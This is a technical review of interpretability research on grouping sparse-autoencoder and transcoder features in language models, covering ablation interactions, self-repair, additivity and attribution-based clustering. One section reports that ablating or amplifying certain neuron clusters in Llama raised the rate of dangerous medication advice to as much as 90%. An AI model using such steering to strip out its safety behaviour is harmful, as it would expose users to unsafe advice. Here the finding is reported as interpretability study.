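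Wang and colleagues avoid this shortage in a different test by drawing the random set from all the features active in the direct answer. They kept only the chosen features, discarded the rest of the activation, and measured how much of the answer's original probability came back. For Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, the shared features restored 115% of it and random sets of the same size restored 8%. For Llama, the figures were 102% and 92%. The choice of features therefore mattered much more in Qwen3-8B than in Llama, where a random set of that size would include most of the shared features anyway.

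Generic features explain part of the difference between models. Wang and colleagues repeated the ablation but left in place every feature that was shared on more than 90% of the questions. Averaged over models and question sets, 87% of the effect remained, but for Llama on LogiQA, leaving ten such features in place reduced the drop in probability from 0.20 to 0.06. Like very dense features, a few generic features could give a co-activation cluster a large effect whatever its theme.

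The experiments on in-context learning and the truth probe show that a well-chosen set of features can have a much larger effect than its size predicts. But the researchers chose features by how consistently they fired on a task, or by their alignment with a probe and how sensitive the output was to them, and not by whether they fired together. The results are evidence that such sets exist, but they don't show that co-activation can identify them. Parsons's comparison of equal-sized sets came closer to testing this, and it found no advantage for features from the same group.

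## Do the features in a cluster act jointly or merely add up?

A matched control compares a cluster with other sets of features, but it doesn't show whether the cluster's members do anything together that they don't do separately. If their effects add up, ablating the members one at a time predicts the effect of ablating the whole cluster, and the cluster is just a convenient summary. Otherwise, single-feature tests can miss a mechanism that a group test would reveal.

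### Measuring the interaction

Let E(S) be the effect of ablating a set of features S, measured as the drop in the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. The *interaction* of the set is its joint effect minus the sum of its members' separate effects:

I(S) = E(S) − Σ E({i}), with the sum over the features i in S

Suppose that removing both A and B always lowers the logit difference by 3. Their separate effects could still follow any of these patterns:

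| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Either feature suffices | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| The model needs both | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

If either feature is enough to support the answer, removing only one has no effect. Removing both then has a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals, and a search that ablates one feature at a time would miss both. If the answer depends on both features, removing either one has the full effect. Single-feature tests then find both, but adding their effects counts the same 3 logits twice and overstates their joint contribution. A hub-and-modifier cluster, like the one for amounts before "of", might work this way, but nobody has ablated it.

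A larger cluster can contain both patterns and still have an interaction of zero. A redundant pair's interaction of +3 would cancel out another pair's −3, so it is worth testing some pairs as well as the whole set.

The choice of measure can also make features appear to interact when their effects on the logits simply add. Suppose the model has two possible answers, the logit difference in favour of the right one is 4, and removing either of two features lowers it by 3. Removing one feature lowers the probability of the right answer from 98% to 73%, a drop of 25 points. Removing both lowers it to 12%, a drop of 86 points, although their effects on the logit difference add exactly. Accuracy has the same problem, because an answer changes only when the logit difference crosses zero.

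KL divergence also exaggerates joint effects, because for small changes it grows with the square of the logit shift. If two answers start out equally likely, shifting the logit difference by 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.005, and shifting it by 0.4 gives 0.020, four times as much. Adding up the divergences that Deng and colleagues measured for single features therefore can't predict the effect of a cluster.

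### Backup and self-repair

Redundancy like this is common in language models, at least among their larger parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. They compared each layer's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when later layers can respond to the ablation.

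For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation might also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this compensation by another attention layer the Hydra effect. Some late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

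Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define *self-repair* as the difference between the total change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

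Some of this happens without a backup component. Before computing logits, a model rescales its final activation to a standard size. If an ablation shortens the activation, the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5, and rescaling enlarges the rest by 2% when the head is removed. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

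Another mechanism is cancellation. If a component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The component's direct effect of 1 therefore overstates its net contribution.

Real backup can reveal a cluster's importance or hide it, depending on whether the backup is inside the cluster. If A and B back each other up and both belong to the cluster, ablating the cluster removes both and the interaction is positive. But suppose A and B each contribute 1.5 logits, and a feature C outside the cluster compensates for 80% of any loss. Removing A or B alone then lowers the logit by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. The cluster looks weak and its interaction is zero, although it normally supplies 3 logits. Measuring the full drop of 3 requires removing C as well.

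To find such backup, a researcher can look for features that become more active after the ablation and remove them too. The researcher can also repeat the ablation with all later components frozen at their original values, but this measures only the cluster's direct effect, not its effects through later layers. Parsons suggested a Hydra effect as a reason for the null result, but McGrath and colleagues explicitly leave open whether features show this effect.

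Compensation can also begin in the next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output sometimes made the next layer write in the missing output's direction instead, most strongly early in the network. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so ablation results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

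In this correction, the next layer almost completely reverses some directions in a layer's output and reinforces others by about half. Removing a cluster in a reversed direction would have little lasting effect, because the next layer would have cancelled its contribution. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the features interact. If the next layer responds in proportion to its input, it shrinks the features' separate effects and their joint effect by the same fraction, so the joint effect still equals the sum of the separate ones.

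### How far do feature effects add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured additivity directly in SAE features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They then removed random subsets of these features, with each feature equally likely to be kept or removed, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They recorded a logit or logit difference for each of 384 subsets per prompt. They used 256 of the subsets to fit a model that adds up a fixed effect for each feature, and tested it on the other 128.

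The main measure, the *additivity residual*, is the share of variation in the output that the sum of single-feature effects does not explain. For comparison, two features that are fully redundant, or that have an effect only together, would have a residual of one third if nothing else affected the output.

The main experiments covered six behaviours, such as copying a name and making a verb agree with its subject, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The median residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so adding up single-feature effects explained over 90% of the variation in each. Including a term for each of the 120 pairs of features raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

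Part of this additivity could come from the later layers responding almost linearly to any small change, whatever the features represent. To check this, Ma and colleagues divided the same total contribution into 16 different pieces. With three features, each new piece could be two thirds of the combined contributions of two features minus one third of the contribution of the other. The three new pieces have the same sum and span the same space as the original contributions, but none of them matches a learned feature.

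| Model and behaviour | Residual, SAE features | Residual, rotated pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, verb agreement | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 6.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, copying a name | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Mistral 7B, comparing numbers | 6.5% | 6.6% |

The SAE features had the lower residual in all 18 combinations, though sometimes by a small margin. This suggests that SAE features are better units than arbitrary directions for adding up effects. However, removing the rotated pieces pushes the model into less natural states. Removing an SAE feature takes it from its normal level to zero, while removing one of the three pieces above raises one feature to 133% of its normal level. This difference may explain some of the gap.

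Additivity was weaker in early layers, where the residual was 11–32%. The residual usually fell with depth, although in Llama it was still 9–26% at layer 27. A feature near the end of the network passes through little further computation, so its effect on the logits is closer to linear. The rotated pieces showed much the same trend, which supports this explanation. Clusters in early layers are therefore more likely to have effects that single-feature tests can't predict.

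Effects added up much less well under steering than under ablation. Ma and colleagues took 16 features with previously published steering strengths, each from a different layer of Llama, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 exam questions. Adding up single-feature effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. This setting resembles the cross-layer clusters of Deng and colleagues more closely than the ablations do. But using accuracy as the measure can itself create interactions. The pairwise model also predicted new combinations worse than the simple sum did in five of the 14 subjects, so its fitted interactions were not reliable in every subject.

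None of these experiments tested co-activation clusters, and the method could easily overlook a redundant one. A residual of 4% is consistent with a fully redundant pair that accounts for 12% of the variation. Larger redundant groups are even harder to detect. If ten of the 16 features formed a cluster in which any one member sufficed, a random subset would remove all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average, so 384 subsets would probably never remove the whole cluster. The low residuals show that effects add up when about half of the strongest features are missing. A researcher has to remove a particular cluster in full to find out whether its features' effects add up too.

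### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removed a whole set of related features. The study used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Munigety trained a small SAE on layer 9 and found features that fire strongly when a particular name is the correct answer and weakly when it is the other name in the prompt. Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was correct, and hardly changed it on others.

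| Name features removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit difference | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.47 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| Correct answers | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task. The top ten features each belong to a different name, so at most one of them matters much on any one prompt. It is therefore misleading to add up fifteen features worth 0.67 logits each and expect them to remove the whole difference of 3.71.

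Adding the features' individual effects predicts the result well. The prompts draw on 16 names, so if each is correct equally often, the ten features should lower the average by 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42, close to the actual drop of 0.39. Munigety reports an average effect of 0.89 for the same features in a later test, which would raise the prediction to 0.56. If the features backed one another up, their joint effect would exceed the sum, but it does not with either figure.

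The model may still have backup elsewhere, since removing the one relevant feature leaves about 3 of the 3.7 logits intact. Other features could represent the same name, or later attention heads could compensate. Earlier researchers found backup heads in this task that took over when the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output were ablated. A better test of redundancy would group all the features that fire for one name and remove them together on prompts where that name is the answer.

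Munigety also found that a feature's effect depends on its context. When the prompts described the same situation in different words, the name features still fired strongly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Measuring features' separate effects with one wording is therefore a poor way to predict their joint effect with another.

### Does a model store interactions separately?

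Activations themselves might represent some interactions between features. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that a model encodes both which concepts are present and how they combine in the same activations. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin distinguishes this kind of combination from co-activation, since two features can often appear together without producing anything new.

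To look for the second kind of information, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a network that uses the features' activations to correct the reconstruction. The network has a linear part, which adds up a contribution from each feature, and a nonlinear part, which multiplies pairs of activations:

nonlinear correction = Σ v_i·v_j·f_i·f_j, with the sum over all pairs of features

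Here f_i is the activation of feature i, and v_i is a learned list of weights. For each pair of features, the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. A pair contributes only when both of its features are active, so this part suits representing combinations.

Training all the parts together cut the reconstruction error by 41%, but most of the gain came from the linear part, which cannot represent an interaction. When Claflin fed the reconstructions back into the model, the linear correction alone reduced the KL divergence from the original output by 50.9%. The nonlinear correction, which uses products of features, reduced it by 8.6% by itself. The two together reduced it by 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the linear correction. These results suggest that the original SAE missed a lot of linear structure, but they are only weak evidence that the model stores interactions separately.

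Claflin also tested whether the nonlinear part affects behaviour. A second SAE split the nonlinear part's internal activity into 7,500 features, and Claflin chose the one that responded most selectively to texts varying in formality and emotion. Changing this feature's strength shifted the logits of four groups of words: formal or casual, and emotional or neutral. The shift depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027), and a comparison feature did not show this pattern.

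This is modest evidence from one selected feature, and it concerns a different kind of interaction from I(S). It shows that one intervention affects some combinations of word types more than others, but it doesn't show that the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. Claflin had already identified an ordinary SAE feature for emotion and another for formality. Ablating each alone and then both together would test the proposal more directly.

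## Do groups built from causal roles explain more than groups built from co-activation?

Researchers can group features by causal role, meaning what activates them and which outputs they raise or lower, instead of by when they fire. The two methods can disagree even in simple cases. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two parts of an activation always have the same value but only the second affects the output. Two features like these would have the highest possible co-activation score, yet ablating the first would not change the output. Two features can also fire on the same tokens while one promotes an answer and the other suppresses it, so ablating both has little effect.

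### Transcoders, attribution graphs and supernodes

To find a feature's causal role, researchers have to trace influence from one feature to another. This is hard with SAEs because a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector nonlinearly, lies between the features of one layer and those of the next. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP with sparse features.

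Each transcoder feature adds its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A feature in a later layer computes its activation from the dot product of the stream with its own encoder direction. Suppose the first feature has an activation of 4, and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the later feature's encoder direction. The first feature then adds 4·0.5 = 2 to the later feature's dot product with the stream. Attention can carry this contribution to other tokens, so researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, which keeps the contributions additive. A cross-layer transcoder works the same way, except that each feature can write to the outputs of several layers.

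An *attribution graph* uses these contributions to link the input tokens, active features and output logits on one prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports 600 to 5,000 features for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B. To make a graph readable, researchers merge features that seem to play the same role into *supernodes*. Doing this by hand takes one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

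The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, depends on a state the prompt doesn't name. In the hand-made graphs, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote "Austin". A public annotation of Gemma's graph sorts 21 features into five supernodes. Grouping features by token-level co-activation might merge the Dallas and Texas steps, because features for both can fire on the token "Dallas".

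### ADAG: grouping by inputs and outputs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They grouped individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, though the method can use either. It has five steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the sum of the five highest logits, and keep the neurons whose result exceeds 0.5% of that sum.
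2. Compute an *attribution profile* for each neuron on each prompt. One list gives how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token. The other gives how much the neuron adds to or subtracts from each of the five logits.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between two neurons' input lists and between their output lists. Replace negative values with zero, take the harmonic mean of the two similarities, and average it over the prompts on which both neurons are in the graph.
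4. Apply spectral clustering to the similarities, with the number of clusters chosen by hand.
5. Ask a language model to describe each cluster's average input and output lists. A second model predicts the lists from each description, and the description with the most accurate predictions becomes the label.

The harmonic mean in the ADAG similarity keeps neurons with opposing effects apart. Suppose two neurons respond to the same tokens (input similarity 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (output similarity −0.8). Their ADAG similarity is zero, whereas averaging the two similarities and rescaling to run from 0 to 1 would give 0.525, which could put the neurons in one cluster. If the output similarity were 0.3, the ADAG similarity would be 2·0.9·0.3/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45, so a weak match on one list still lowers the score.

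Arora and colleagues compared several clustering rules on questions about state capitals. The table shows three of these rules, each with 64 clusters. Variation in size is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean.

| Rule | Silhouette score | Variation in size | Pairs in a cluster with entirely opposing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Rescaled plain average | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.5% |
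| K-means on the joined lists | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

The ADAG rule does best on all three measures, partly because two of them, the silhouette score and the test for opposing outputs, use the same profiles that the rule uses to build its clusters. Its silhouette score of 0.19 also means that the clusters are not well separated.

To test the labels, Arora and colleagues compared a human expert's descriptions of eight supernodes, which people had assembled for the Dallas question, with descriptions by language models. Predictions from the two sets of descriptions were about equally accurate for the input lists, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. For the output lists, predictions from the models' descriptions were more accurate, at 0.81 against 0.65. However, the models' scores come from the best of 20 attempts per supernode.

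### What happens when ADAG clusters are removed or amplified

On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. These results fit the two-step account, in which one group supplies the state and another maps a state to its capital. Ablating a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

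The other clusters mattered much less. Arora and colleagues list 25 clusters for this prompt, and for 22 of them, ablation left "Austin" at 94% or more. The state step is harder to see on a second prompt, whose answer is Sacramento. Ablating the cluster "Los Angeles California" left the correct answer at 89.1%, compared with about 94% after most other ablations. Either other neurons also supply the state, or the model relies less on that step for California.

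In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give dangerous medical advice. The user is in a rush, has five pills left and has forgotten which to take next. They grouped neurons into 20 clusters using 150 variants of this prompt, then steered the model on the original wording by zeroing or doubling each cluster's activations. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 50 replies for each setting, and rated 28% harmful without steering. The table gives the correlation between each cluster's attribution and the rate of harmful replies across the variants.

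| Label | Neurons | Correlation | Harmful replies, ablated | Harmful replies, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

When ablated, the first two clusters have the effect their correlations predict, but the other three have the opposite effect. For example, the cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" should suppress harmful advice, but ablating it eliminated that advice. This may be because the attributions cover only the first token of the reply, while the harm depends on the tokens that follow. Arora and colleagues suggest that the cluster labelled "urgent medication reminders" is responsible for following instructions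 in general. So even when features are grouped by causal role, a cluster's label may not predict the effect of intervening on it.

Arora and colleagues compared these interventions only with the unsteered model, not with random sets of neurons of the same size. General damage to the model may explain part of the results, since ablating the first cluster raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because ablating the first two clusters and doubling them changed the rate of harmful replies in opposite directions.

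### Grouping influential features by what activates them

ADAG uses causal influence both to choose the neurons and to group them. Other methods use it only to choose features, then group those features by the text they activate on.

Birardi and Paulo's method, *probe prompting*, starts from an attribution graph made with a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. A language model writes a few short probes about the concepts in the prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature fires most strongly and assigns it a role by fixed rules. If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, the method names it after that word, for example "Texas". A feature that peaks on several related words counts as a concept feature, and one that fires diffusely counts as a relationship feature. In layer 7 or later, a feature that peaks on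 function words such as "is" counts as promoting a content word within seven tokens.

For instance, one feature peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes, it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so it is named "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes.

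Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes by swapping entities. To make the model give Minnesota's capital instead of Indiana's, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota. They counted a swap as successful if the continuation contained the first token of the new answer. They let attention change in response, although it is fixed in the attribution graph. One control used random features, with the same number in each layer as the labelled set. Another used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence.

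| Question | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The success rates for labelled supernodes are generous because each pair was scored on the best of seven combinations of supernodes, such as state only or state and capital, and the steering strength was adjusted if the default failed. Steering the city, state and capital together at the default strength succeeded on 31.5% of the state pairs. But random features succeeded on only 0.2% at that strength, so the search over combinations and strengths does not explain the advantage of labelled supernodes.

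The random sets excluded every feature in a relevant supernode, and Birardi and Paulo did not match them for activation strength. In three of the four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled sets did, but they did not steer the model towards the new one. The most influential features also performed poorly, which shows that high influence alone does not identify a useful group.

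Adding features sometimes made the swaps succeed less often. For state capitals, steering the state features alone worked on 24.1% of pairs. Adding the capital features raised this to 43.6%, while adding the city features instead lowered it to 15.8%. For books, steering the book and author features worked on 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character features cut this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city and character features represent the model's input, and the others represent what it should output. A thematic cluster for Texas could easily contain state, capital and city features, so these results are evidence for keeping features with different roles apart. Success with the capital features is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning, because some of them promote the answer directly.

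The comparison with the hand-made Dallas supernodes is further evidence against group size as the explanation. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 states and the hand-made ones for 38. The automatic method amplified an average of 96.5 features per attempt, while the hand-made method amplified only four. Amplifying the 100 most influential features succeeded for only six states. However, a small group is not always enough. In swaps meant to produce Facebook's founder, the full set of 67 features sometimes worked, but its ten most influential members never did.

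*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) also groups influential features by what activates them. The paper represents each SAE feature by the tokens that activate it most strongly, weighted by activation. Each token is a point in a shared space, given by the model's activations at all layers. The distance between two features is the least work (weight times distance moved) needed to move the weight of one onto the other. For example, suppose one feature has half its weight at 0 on a line and half at 1, and another has half at 1 and half at 2. Moving half the weight from 0 to 2 makes them match, so the distance is 0.5·2 = 1.

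This distance can be small even if the features never share a token, so it can group features for related words that token-level co-activation would miss. It also works for features in different layers. But it depends only on what activates the features, so two features that fire in similar contexts but have opposite effects on the answer can end up in one supernode.

### What the groups leave out

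Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. It starts with the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or drops groups. It is not given information about which features influence which others. For 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries, the method found a supernode for the unstated state or country. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

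The method failed on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the result. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism, and most named surface details such as particular digits. The labels still did well on standard tests, so labels can be coherent without explaining how the model gets its answer. In one test, a language model had to pick a supernode's member from ten feature descriptions, and it was right 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

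For the questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues also compared transcoder features with raw MLP neurons:

| Unit | Average number in a graph | Number grouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

The researchers infer that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the researchers kept more than three times as many neurons as transcoder features per graph so that similar numbers would be grouped. The extra neurons are less influential and may be harder to relate to the question. But the neuron groups did sometimes miss a step. For a question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont.

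Even with transcoders, about 40% of the features in these graphs remain ungrouped, although pruning had already removed most of the less influential ones. Ungrouped features may still be meaningful, since GPT-5 mini was instructed to leave out most features for grammar and punctuation. They may also affect the answer, so a set of supernodes can identify a real step in the computation without accounting for all of it.

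The share of influence that passes through the groups measures coverage better than the share of features they contain. In Birardi and Paulo's Dallas graph, 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output passed through the eight automatic supernodes, and 30% through the hand-made ones. Nearly half of the influence bypassed even the larger set. The graph also holds attention fixed, so these figures don't cover how the model computed where to attend. To support a claim that the supernodes explain the whole behaviour, researchers would need to ablate everything outside them and check whether the model still answers correctly.

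### Do activations or gradients better predict an ablation?

A grouping method also depends on which features it starts with. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predict the sign of an ablation's effect far more often than a linear fit to activations does, which favours choosing features by attribution. Part of the gap comes from how they set up the fit, which used only the last token of the prompt. Many features had an effect but never fired on that token, so the fit predicted no change, which they counted as an error. When they averaged the activations over all positions instead, most of these false predictions of no change disappeared, but the fit still overstated the effects.

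Guo and colleagues also compared whole sets of features, choosing up to ten per task by each method on some prompts and ablating them on others. Sets chosen by gradient-based attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the linear fit, in every combination of model and task. The advantage remained after adjusting for the length of the removed vector. Sets chosen by attribution also had larger average effects than sets chosen by a more elaborate statistical method that allows for dependence between features in three of the four models, but smaller ones in Gemma 2 2B. They designed this comparison after seeing their overall results. It measured only the size of the effects, so the sets chosen by attribution may not be more specific.

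Gradients also become less reliable as interventions grow. When Guo and colleagues steered features by an amount equal to their maximum activation, attribution still predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that amount, the effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. Attribution profiles therefore predict the effects of ablation better than those of strong amplification.

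### A direct comparison

None of these works compares co-activation clusters with attribution clusters on the same task. Arora and colleagues compare ways of clustering the same attribution profiles. Birardi and Paulo use random features and highly influential features as controls, and explain that no standard method of clustering features exists to serve as a baseline. Guo and colleagues choose sets of features but do not cluster them.

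A fair comparison would start with one pool of features, such as those active on questions about state capitals. Researchers would group these features once by co-activation over a large text sample and once by attribution profile, which records each feature's contribution to the logits. Both groupings would have the same number of groups and similar group sizes. Researchers would then ablate and amplify the groups on prompts with new states and wordings, tuning the steering strength for each grouping method on separate prompts. The test prompts must be new because the test measures the same logits as the attribution profiles, which gives the attribution groups an advantage on the prompts used to build them. The researchers would also need matched random groups and a measure of side effects on unrelated questions.

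Comparing co-activation groups with attribution groups twice, once using all active features and once using only the influential ones, would separate the benefit of choosing influential features from the benefit of grouping them well. If co-activation did as well as attribution when both started from the influential features, most of attribution's advantage would come from how it chooses features, not how it groups them.

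Cases where the two methods group features differently would be the most informative. Suppose a co-activation cluster for Texas contains some features that promote "Austin" and others that suppress it. Splitting the cluster by output effect should produce two groups that change the answer in opposite directions, each by more than the whole cluster does. Group size could not explain these larger effects, because both groups would be smaller than the cluster.
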